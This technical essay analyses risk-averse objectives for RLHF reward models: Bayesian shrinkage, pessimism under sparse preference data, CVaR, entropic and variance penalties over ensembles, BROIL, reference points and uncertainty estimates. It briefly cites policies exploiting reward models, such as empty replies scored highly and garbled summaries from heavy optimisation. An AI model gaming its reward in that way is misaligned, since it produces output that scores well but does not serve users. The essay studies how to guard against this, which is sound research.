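When all options have the same prior and the same noise, this correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The trainer should expect less from the best option but still choose it. Unequal noise can change the choice. With the same prior, an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 3 becomes 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 0.5 becomes 1.33.

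Here expected-value optimisation rejects the higher but less reliable score, much as a penalty on uncertainty would. But the two methods adjust low scores in opposite directions. Expected-value optimisation raises an estimate of −3 with a noise variance of 1 to −1.5, because part of the bad result was probably noise, whereas a penalty on uncertainty would lower it further.

The correction works only if the prior is right. If true values had a variance of 0.25 instead of the assumed 1, an option with an estimate of 3 would be worth 0.6 on average, and a trainer who expected 1.5 would still overestimate it by 0.9. Trainers have little basis for a prior about the strange text that a heavily optimised policy produces, and a standard reward model outputs a fitted score without explicitly correcting it. A penalty on uncertain scores can then be a rough guard against excessive optimism. This is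 a practical reason for caution, and its strength depends on how inaccurate the trainer's estimates are.

### Replies that the comparisons barely cover

The most precise argument for pessimism concerns sparse data. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. They construct a case with four possible replies in which the usual approach keeps failing no matter how much data the trainer collects.

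For the university question, suppose one feature is urging the user to resign today, with a true weight of −1, and another is warmth, with a true weight of 0.1.

| Reply | True reward | Number of comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, urges resignation | −0.9 | $n - 1$ |
| Cool, urges resignation | −1 | $n$ |
| Cool, does not urge it | 0 | 1 |
| Warm, does not urge it | 0.1 | 0 |

Almost all the comparisons are between the two replies that urge resignation, so they provide information only about warmth. Only one comparison, between the two cool replies, provides information about whether urging resignation is good. The rater picks the worse reply in that comparison with probability 0.27. The reward weights that best fit the data then favour urging resignation, and a trainer who maximises the fitted reward picks one of the two worst replies. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected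 loss stays above 0.1 for any $n$.

Their pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the comparisons, and values each policy at its lowest reward over that set. One comparison cannot rule out that urging resignation is very bad, so both replies that do it get a low value. The many comparisons about warmth pin down its weight, and the method settles on the warm reply that does not urge resignation. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and leaving out a small regularisation term, its loss satisfies

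$$\text{loss} \le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ depends on how large rewards can be, and $\kappa$ is small when the comparisons cover the features of the best policy well.

The bound requires the data to cover only the best policy well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pessimistic method can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, a method may do much worse than such a policy unless the data cover every policy it could choose.

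Zhu and colleagues compare pessimism with the best-fitting weights, not with a Bayesian average, and their guarantee does not contradict the mean-reward argument. Suppose that urging resignation is equally likely to have a true weight of +1 or −1, and that $n$ is large. The trainer who follows the best fit errs when the lone rater does, and loses about 0.27 on average whichever weight is true. The pessimistic trainer never urges resignation, and so loses nothing if the weight is −1 but about 1 if it is +1, for an average loss of 0.5. The guarantee does not help when the weight is +1, because the data barely cover the best reply.

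So the theorem supports caution for a trainer who above all wants to avoid doing worse than well-tested replies, but not for one who wants the best result on average.

Barla and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which two actions have almost the same estimated reward but the higher estimate is much more uncertain. They consider the other action more reasonable. If the estimates are proper Bayesian averages, choosing this safer action slightly lowers expected reward. If the estimates are raw scores above the prior mean, shrinking them toward that mean according to their uncertainty would put the safer action ahead without any risk aversion.

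The theorem also does not transfer easily to a chat model. When rewards are not linear in known features, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that more data does not remove. They acknowledge that the method may not be directly usable with neural networks, and suggest the KL penalty as another way to introduce pessimism.

### Lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue for caution when a system meets something its designer never thought about. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target by dirt paths and stay off the grass. The engineer did not consider lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives through the lava it later encounters.

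Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and only for the environment the engineer had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the written weights and $w^*$ for the true ones, the model of the engineer is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)]\big)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the route $\xi$ that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) measures how well the engineer designs rewards. Under this model, the engineer is likely to write a reward that leads to good routes in training. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for the true weights. Because the training maps contain no lava, every possible weight for lava would have produced the same routes, so the robot remains unsure about the lava weight.

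In the experiments, lava covered 5 per cent of the terrain in the test maps. The robot drew a sample of possible reward weights and planned its route for the worst of them. It avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings instead of a lava detector. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets.

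The robot avoids the lava because it plans for the worst case; uncertainty about the weight would not be enough on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had estimated. Suppose that crossing the unknown terrain is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that the short cut saves 2. The expected gain is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses, while one that plans for the worst case goes round because it could lose 8.

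Going round seems obviously right, but mainly because the reader knows that lava is dangerous. If unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous, with, say, a 0.7 probability of being worth −10, crossing it has an expected value of −4. The short cut's benefit doesn't outweigh that, so a robot that maximises expected value also goes round. If the terrain were good, a robot that plans for the worst case would miss out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

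For chat models, some evidence suggests that unfamiliar replies with high scores are more often bad (lava) than good (gold), at least where a policy has been searching for high scores. AutoJudge gave high scores to empty replies, and heavily optimised policies produced garbled summaries. A trainer who believes such replies are usually bad can lower their expected reward directly. Worst-case planning does not need an estimate of how bad they are, but it treats an unusually good answer the same way.

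### Where the zero comes from

Each worst-case choice above depends on comparing a reply's score under one hypothesis with its score under another, a comparison that preference data do not justify. The table shows how shifting or stretching the tact hypothesis's scores affects replies A and B when the candour hypothesis's scores stay the same.

| Scores on the tact hypothesis | Average reward (A, B) | Choice by average | Worst case (A, B) | Choice by worst case |
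|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before: A 1, B −1 | 1, 1.4 | B | 1, −1 | A |
| Plus 4: A 5, B 3 | 2.6, 3 | B | 1, 3 | B |
| Doubled: A 2, B −2 | 1.4, 1 | A | 1, −2 | A |

With 4 added to both scores, the tact hypothesis still predicts that 88 per cent of raters will prefer A, so no number of comparisons could show which version is correct. But the worst-case choice changes from A to B. The choice by average stays the same, because the shift raises both replies' averages by 1.6.

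Doubling the scores flips the choice by average instead. Comparisons can in principle reveal this change, since the predicted preference for A rises from 88 to 98 per cent, but only if we assume that raters are equally noisy on both hypotheses. As Zhu and colleagues note, the rewards in the formula can be divided by an extra parameter, called a temperature. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every prediction the same. Expected-value optimisation therefore also depends on an assumption, namely that a point of reward is worth the same on every hypothesis.

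A trainer can create a common zero by measuring every reply against a reference, but the choice of reference can decide the outcome. If A is the reference, B scores +2 on the candour hypothesis and −2 on the tact hypothesis, so the worst-case rule picks A. If B is the reference, A scores −2 on candour and +2 on tact, so the rule picks B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that, with two actions, the one whose features are set to zero always wins unless the other is better under every candidate reward.

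The best justification for a reference is that it is a real fallback, such as the reply the starting model would have given. Caution then means avoiding replies that would leave the user worse off than the fallback would, on any hypothesis the trainer takes seriously. The fallback does not have to be equally good on every hypothesis, because the trainer is judging changes from it.

Other choices are made more for convenience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting state, the average features of its training routes, and a measure of the total reward available on a map. The training average worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. Barla and colleagues set the average reward of the replies in the data distribution to zero.

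As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common set of features in the data as the reference. In their four-reply example, the method would fail under this rule. The most common reply is the cool one that urges resignation. Relative to that reply, adding warmth is a well-tested improvement, while dropping the advice to resign is a gamble that rests on one comparison. The pessimistic trainer would therefore keep urging resignation and lose about 1 every time. The method succeeds in the example because the features give the cool reply that does not urge resignation a reward of zero on every hypothesis. The theorem still holds with the most common reply as the reference, but $\kappa$ becomes so large that the bound no longer rules out the loss.

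A common scale needs a second fixed point. A trainer could set a refusal at 0 and a careful human answer at 1 under every hypothesis, but this assumes that the gap between them matters equally under each. The trainer could instead ask people about gambles, such as what risk of a harmful reply they would accept for a given chance of an excellent one, which would be closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of utility. For an ensemble trained on the same comparisons, a shared scale is a reasonable starting point, because every network has been fitted to the same raters' consistency. The comparisons don't set a shared zero, so the trainer still has to choose a reference for it.

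## How are risk-averse objectives written and computed?

Before choosing a formula for risk aversion, a trainer has to decide which possibilities the formula will cover. It could cover the reward functions that might be the true one, or the replies that the policy might produce, all scored by a single reward function that the trainer trusts.

### Doubtful rewards and unlucky replies

Researchers have applied conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of possibilities, both to a language model's outputs and to uncertainty about the reward function. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one reward model fixed and trains a language model to improve the worst fraction of its possible replies to each prompt. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) also uses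 a fixed reward model and aims to prevent rare toxic outputs. It takes the worst fraction of a whole batch of prompts and replies, so training concentrates on the hardest prompts. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) draws many possible reward functions and evaluates a policy under the worst fraction of them.

Suppose a chat model is answering the user who was thinking of leaving a job for university. Of every 100 replies it might give, 99 score 2 and one is an insult that scores −8. Every plausible reward function agrees on these scores. The average reward is 1.9. CVaR over the worst 1 per cent of replies is −8, so training to maximise it would concentrate on removing the insult. CVaR over reward functions is 1.9, because the model's average reward is 1.9 whichever function is true.

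Suppose the model always gives the same reply, which the trainer's reward model scores at 2 and some other plausible reward functions score at −2. CVaR over replies is 2, since every sample is the same, but CVaR over reward functions is lower. Applying CVaR to replies therefore doesn't protect the trainer against a mistaken reward model, while applying it to reward functions gives no extra weight to rare bad replies.

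In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) learn a distribution of rewards that is wider where comparisons are scarce. They represent an item's chance of winning a comparison by a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. With 3 wins and 1 loss, the estimated chance is 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points; with 300 wins and 100 losses, the estimate is the same but the standard deviation falls to 2 points. They then apply CVaR to the total return, which varies both because the rewards are uncertain and because events can turn out differently.

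The rest of this section is about uncertain rewards.

### One ensemble, several rules

Suppose the trainer has ten reward models and two candidate replies to the university question. The bold reply tells the user to resign now. Eight of the models score it at 2 and two score it at −2. The safe reply suggests asking the university about fees and deadlines before resigning, and all ten models score it at 0.5. Assume for now that the models share the same zero point.

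Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining such scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. The table adds three others. In the formulas, $r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $K$ is the number of models, $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, with divisor $K$. The safe reply gets 0.5 under every rule because every model gives it that score.

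| Rule | Formula | Value of the bold reply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 1.2 | Bold |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −2 | Safe |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | 0.94 | Bold |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | −0.08 | Safe |
| 10% quantile | lowest score with at least 10% of models at or below it | −2 | Safe |
| 50% quantile (median) | lowest score with at least 50% of models at or below it | 2 | Bold |
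| CVaR at 50% | average of the worst half | 0.4 | Safe |
| Entropic, $\beta$ = 5 | $-\beta\log\big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\big)$ | 0.90 | Bold |
| Entropic, $\beta$ = 1 | $-\beta\log\big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\big)$ | −0.46 | Safe |

The mean is the expected-value rule if each model is equally likely to be right. Coste and colleagues point out that one faulty model can distort the mean. If nine models scored a reply at 0 and the tenth scored it at 10, the mean would be 1, enough to beat the safe reply, while the minimum would be 0. The minimum overrates a reply only if every model does, but a single model that wrongly gives a good reply a low score can rule it out.

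A quantile does not reflect how bad the scores below it are. At the 30 per cent level the bold reply gets 2, and would still get 2 if the two critical models had scored it at −200. CVaR includes those lower scores. Here it is the average of the worst five scores, two of −2 and three of 2, which is 0.4.

The textbook formula for CVaR is the average of all scores at or below the quantile, and it gives the wrong answer for an ensemble like this one. The 50 per cent quantile is 2 and all ten scores are at or below 2, so the formula returns the ordinary mean, 1.2. Brown and colleagues therefore use a version that works for any distribution. With $\alpha$ for the fraction of worst cases,

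$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - r,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which scores fall below it. At $\eta$ = 2, only the two critical models' scores fall below the threshold, by 4 each, so the average shortfall is 0.8 and the expression equals 2 − 0.8/0.5 = 0.4. At $\eta$ = 0 the expression equals −0.8, and no threshold gives a higher value than $\eta$ = 2.

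This version is also convenient in training, because the trainer can adjust the threshold and the policy together. Liu and colleagues use a neural network to predict the threshold for each prompt and each value of $\alpha$, and give $\alpha$ to the policy as an input, so that whoever deploys the model can choose how cautious it is. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate the tail more simply, by training on the worst part of each batch. They start with the whole batch and gradually reduce the share they use, because a policy trained only on failures early on would have few successful replies to learn from.

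We can also calculate CVaR by reweighting the models. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the lowest average an adversary could produce by changing the weights of the possibilities, if no weight may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At 50 per cent, the weight of each critical model can rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Together the two count for 0.4, and the average is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, as before.

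### An adversary who pays for each change

The entropic rule has a similar interpretation, but the adversary pays a price for changing the weights instead of facing a cap. Hahami and colleagues use this to connect the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. They start from a distribution $p$ over the reward of a reply, such as a weight of 0.1 on each of ten models. The adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that results:

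$$\tilde{r} = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

For an ensemble, $Q$ is a list of weights $q_i$ that add up to 1, and the total is

$$\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of weight from one model to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to $q_i$, which is $r_i + \beta\log(q_i/p_i) + \beta$, therefore has to be the same for every model. It follows that

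$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

So the adversary increases the weight of low scores exponentially. Taking logarithms gives $\log(q_i/p_i) = -r_i/\beta - \log Z$, so the cost is $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta\log Z$. Its first term cancels the expected reward in the total, which leaves

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

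For the bold reply with $\beta$ = 5, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two critical models from 0.2 to 0.36. This lowers the expected reward to 0.57, and adding the penalty of 0.33 gives a total of 0.90. With $\beta$ = 1, the same change in weights carries a smaller penalty, so the adversary raises the critical models' weight further, to 0.93. The expected reward falls to −1.73 and the penalty is 1.27, for a total of −0.46. The choice switches from the bold reply to the safe one when $\beta$ falls below about 2.4.

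The other rules follow from this formula. When $\beta$ is large, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the unusual scores are low ones. As $\beta$ grows without limit, every term after the first vanishes and only the mean remains. In terms of the adversary, any change to the weights has become too expensive.

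To see what happens as $\beta$ approaches zero, take the lowest score out of the logarithm:

$$\tilde{r} = r_{\min} - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-(r - r_{\min})/\beta}\big]$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, scores above the lowest contribute almost nothing to the expectation, which approaches the fraction of models that give the lowest score, here 0.2. The logarithm of the expectation stays finite as $\beta$ shrinks, so the second term goes to zero and the result is the minimum.

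If the reward has a normal (Gaussian) distribution, all terms after the variance are exactly zero. This follows from the standard formula $\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}] = e^{\mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2}$ with $t = -1/\beta$, which gives

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The two variance rows in the table therefore correspond to the two entropic rows. Their values differ (0.94 against 0.90, and −0.08 against −0.46) because the ensemble's scores are far from normally distributed.

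The variance formula and the exact formula can select different replies. At $\beta$ = 2 the variance formula gives the bold reply 0.56 and selects it, while the exact value is 0.35, which is lower than the safe reply's 0.5. The variance formula leaves out $\kappa_3$, so it penalises unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. Suppose eight models scored another reply at 0.4 and two scored it at 4.4. This reply has the same mean and variance as the bold one, so at $\beta$ = 1 the variance formula also gives it −0.08. The exact formula gives it 0.62, because the two high scores have little effect and the result stays close to the other eight. This seems right, since even the lowest scores are only 0.1 below the safe reply's.

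### When uncertainty raises the score

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty makes a reply look better. It comes from control as inference, a way of treating the choice of an action as a problem of statistical inference. The trainer imagines observing that a reply was "optimal", and assumes that a reply with reward $r$ has a probability of $e^{r/\beta}$ of being so. (For this to be a probability, the scores have to be shifted so that the highest possible one is 0.)

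If the reward is uncertain, the probability that the reply is optimal is the average $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, then gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with an effective reward of

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

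The value is never below the mean. For a normal distribution it is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the variance is now a bonus of the same size as the earlier penalty. The bold reply gets 1.42 at $\beta$ = 5 and 1.78 at $\beta$ = 1, and ranks first in both cases.

So whether uncertainty should count for or against a reply depends on the trainer's assumptions, not on the scores alone. Uncertainty lowers the effective reward if the trainer assumes an adversary who distorts the reward distribution, but raises it if the trainer assumes that $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability of being optimal and averages over the unknown reward. Hahami and colleagues recommend assuming an adversary to prevent overoptimisation, and describe the optimistic formula as the Bayesian answer when robustness is not a concern.

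That description depends on their assumption about $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a trainer certain that the eight favourable models were right would multiply the bold reply's probability by $e^2$, or 7.4, before rescaling, while one certain that the two critical models were right would multiply it by 0.14. The optimistic formula averages these factors across the ten models to get 5.9. But an ordinary Bayesian who wants the highest expected reward after the KL penalty would average the scores before taking the exponential, giving a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3. Under the usual RLHF objective, the neutral choice is therefore the mean score, and both the bonus and the penalty depart from it.

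### How much pessimism?

The variance rule requires the trainer to choose $\lambda$. Hahami and colleagues propose to remove this choice by using the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the KL penalty, which makes $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles. The KL coefficient controls how far the policy can move from the starting model, and the adversary's coefficient controls how far the adversary can move from the believed distribution of rewards.

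Using one number for both has large practical consequences. Coste and colleagues ran some of their training with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Under the proposed rule, that KL coefficient would require a $\lambda$ of 50, 500 times the value they used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for variance estimates that don't match the real uncertainty. A trainer who adopted the theoretical value without first checking those estimates would get a very different objective.

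At such low values of $\beta$, the exact formula is almost the same as taking the minimum. It can exceed the lowest score by at most $\beta\log K$, which for ten models and a $\beta$ of 0.01 is about 0.02. The variance formula has no such floor. At $\beta$ = 0.25 the exact value of the bold reply is −1.60, while the variance formula gives

$$1.2 - \frac{2.56}{2 \times 0.25} = -3.92$$

No weighted average of scores between −2 and 2 can equal −3.92. A reply that all ten models scored at −2.5 would have no variance and would keep its −2.5, so the rule would rank it above the bold reply even though every model scores it lower. This error cannot occur under CVaR, the minimum or the exact entropic formula, because raising a reply's score on every model never lowers its value under those rules.

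Hahami and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble of the same shape, but they recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles because the later terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the relative error in the estimated variance is already about 71 per cent. The formula is a reasonable approximation when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the scores, but in actual training runs $\beta$ is often far smaller than that. A trainer could avoid the worst results by never letting the penalised score fall below the ensemble's minimum.

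With few models, the exact formula's estimate is too high on average, because a small ensemble can easily contain none of the models that would give a low score. If a fifth of all the reward models a trainer could have produced would score the bold reply at −2, an ensemble of five would include none of them about a third of the time, and every rule in the table would then score the reply at 2. When the reward distribution has extremely low scores in its tail, the exponential average may be unstable or even infinite, and Hahami and colleagues suggest using CVaR or another quantile-based rule instead.

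### Giving the models a common zero

The ensemble example assumed that the models' scores were comparable. But the models are trained on comparisons, which do not set a common zero for their scores. Adding a constant to one model's scores can change which reply has the highest minimum score across the models, as it did with the candour and tact hypotheses.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this while training the reward models. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, they add a small penalty to the usual loss:

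$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A model that scored a pair of replies at 5 and 3 can reduce the penalty to zero by scoring them at 1 and −1, which leaves the difference of 2 and the predicted preference unchanged. If every model in the ensemble does this, a score of zero represents roughly the midpoint between the two replies in a typical training pair for that prompt. The minimum, the median and the variance can then reflect disagreement about the replies instead of arbitrary constants in each model's scores.

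Xu and colleagues achieve something similar by requiring the rewards of all items in their data to sum to zero. A reward of 2 then means an 88 per cent chance of beating an average item. Reward models trained on ratings of individual replies, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem because their scores have a fixed meaning.

Both methods assume that typical replies are equally good according to every model. This is harmless when the trainer wants to know which reply to a prompt is better than usual. But if every training reply to some prompt was dangerous, a score of zero would represent a dangerous reply, and a positive minimum would mean only that every model scored a new reply as less bad than those.

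Reward models that share a common zero can still differ in scale. Doubling all scores also doubles the minimum and CVaR, so their choices stay the same. The entropic rule's choice can change unless $\beta$ is halved. At $\beta$ = 4, it values the bold reply at 0.82 and selects it. With all scores doubled, it values the bold reply at 0.71 and the safe one at 1, so it selects the safe one. A value of $\beta$ or $\lambda$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how widely the reward models' scores are spread.

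### Mixing the average with the worst cases

A trainer may want some protection against bad reward functions without ignoring the average. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of Brown and colleagues, combines the two. If $\psi(\pi, R)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does under reward function $R$, BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_R[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1 - w)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

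A weight $w$ of 1 gives expected-value optimisation and a weight of 0 gives pure CVaR. The original paper writes $\lambda$ for this weight, and its $\alpha$ of 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent. For a policy that always gives the bold reply, with CVaR at 50 per cent, the objective is $0.4 + 0.8w$. This exceeds the safe reply's 0.5 when $w$ is above 0.125, so a small weight on the average is enough to favour the bold reply. With CVaR at 20 per cent, $w$ must be above 0.78.

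BROIL evaluates a whole policy under each reward function, whereas the ensemble rules above evaluate one reply at a time, and the results can differ. Suppose one reward model scores two replies at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 2. Each reply has a minimum score of 0, so a third reply that both models score at 0.5 would beat both. But a policy that gives each of the first two replies half the time averages 1 under either model, so its worst case is 1. Rules applied to single replies cannot account for this kind of hedging, but they are easy to add to ordinary RLHF because the trainer only has to replace one score with another.

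Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a simulated factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacing a part is expensive, but keeping an old one carries a small chance of a very large cost. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and calculated CVaR over the worst 1 per cent. The best policy never replaced a part when all the weight was on the average, but with all the weight on CVaR it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate weights greatly improved the worst cases while making the average only slightly worse.

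They also compared two choices of $\psi$: the policy's expected return, and that return minus the return of the person who demonstrated the task. In a small grid world, the demonstrator stayed on white squares and avoided red ones, whose reward was unknown. With $w$ = 0, a policy trained on the difference never entered a red square, while one trained on the plain return took a short cut through one. The choice of reference matters here too. Entering red squares is risky relative to the demonstrator, who never did it, but in absolute terms a long route over white squares could also turn out to have a low return.

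For problems with a limited number of states, BROIL is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. A language model has far too many possible texts for that. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to policy gradients, the family of training algorithms that includes PPO. Each training step goes as follows:

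1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of its behaviour.
2. Score the same batch under each of the $N$ possible reward functions, which gives an average return $v_i$ for each.
3. Find the CVaR threshold $\eta$ by trying each $v_i$ in the formula given earlier.
4. Update the policy, weighting each reward function by its probability times $w$, plus an extra $(1-w)/\alpha$ if its $v_i$ is at or below the threshold.

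So the policy learns most from the reward functions under which it currently does worst. Each step needs $N$ times as much scoring but doesn't require generating any more behaviour, which often takes more compute than scoring.

In one test, a simulated robot could take a short cut through a grey area that was worth 5 points on average but had a 5 per cent chance of losing 500. As Javed and colleagues reduced $w$, the robot went round the area more often, but training became unstable when $w$ was close to 0. A policy trained with $w$ = 0, which puts all the weight on the worst cases, did worse on both the average and CVaR than one trained with $w$ = 0.2. The researchers think the abrupt cut-off at the threshold was responsible, but replacing CVaR with the smoother entropic rule gave similar results.

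In another test, the robot had to infer from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. Several reward functions fitted the comparisons. Their average gave about as much weight to being in the white central area as to collecting rubbish. A robot trained on this average could do well by staying in the white area, and it collected only 1.6 pieces per episode. Some of the reward functions penalised being in the white area, so a risk-averse robot could not rely on that strategy, and it collected 8.4 pieces.

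The test also included RAIL, an imitation method that applies CVaR to the outcomes of a single learned reward function. The robot trained with RAIL collected 1.1 pieces. According to Javed and colleagues, the gap exists because RAIL does not account for uncertainty about the reward function. But RAIL also differed in other ways, such as learning from only the better demonstration in each pair. The comparison with the average reward function is fairer, because both robots used the same set of possible reward functions. Even so, the reported result was for the best of several values of $w$, 0.8, which still puts most of the weight on the average.

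## Can a reward model tell where it is wrong?

The risk-averse rules described above lower a reply's score when several reward models disagree about it, or when one model gives it a wide range of possible rewards. They protect a trainer only if the disagreement or range is largest where the reward is wrong. Otherwise they penalise good replies and leave bad ones with high scores.

### How trainers estimate the uncertainty

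Most trainers use an ensemble of reward models that start from different random values, and can also train each one on a different sample of the comparisons. The models' scores for a reply should then differ more when it resembles fewer training examples.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate versions of a reward model with 2 billion parameters take up about 90 gigabytes. It instead uses one shared network with ten small output layers, which takes up 9.34 gigabytes in total. The ten layers still gave different scores to the same replies, but this disagreement is useful for risk aversion only if it is greatest where the scores are wrong.

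*RewardUQ* (2026) describes other methods that need few computing resources. One trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a fixed network. Another uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network so that repeated runs give different scores.

A Bayesian final layer needs only one network. The network turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top z$. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over the weights $\theta$, and the uncertainty of a reward is approximately

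$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ represent the preferred and rejected replies in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly we assume, before seeing the comparisons, that the weights are near zero. Suppose $z$ contains only two features, warmth and urging the user to resign. In 100 comparisons the replies differ by 1 in warmth alone, and in one comparison they differ by 1 in urging alone. With $\lambda$ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 for a reply that is only warm and 0.71 for one that only urges resignation.

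This method measures uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. If the network gives a real statistic and an invented one the same features, both get the same reward and the same uncertainty.

Other reward models predict a distribution directly, for example by outputting a mean and a variance, or a probability for each grade from bad to good. They learn to predict a wide distribution where raters' choices vary, so the width mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. On unfamiliar text, the predicted width is an extrapolation and may be too narrow.

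### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on 50,719 more, along with 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which were less familiar to the models. Their reward models had 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each member of an ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and training then adjusted the whole network. Each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all, drawn separately for each member.

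A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. For example, among all pairs where it gives one summary a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, raters prefer that summary 70 per cent of the time. The ensemble's averaged predictions, which reflect its total uncertainty, were close to calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

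But calibration alone does not show where a model is wrong. A model that gave every reply a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain in two situations where the true chances are 20 and 40 per cent. It rains on 30 per cent of days overall, so the forecasts look calibrated even though they are wrong in both situations.

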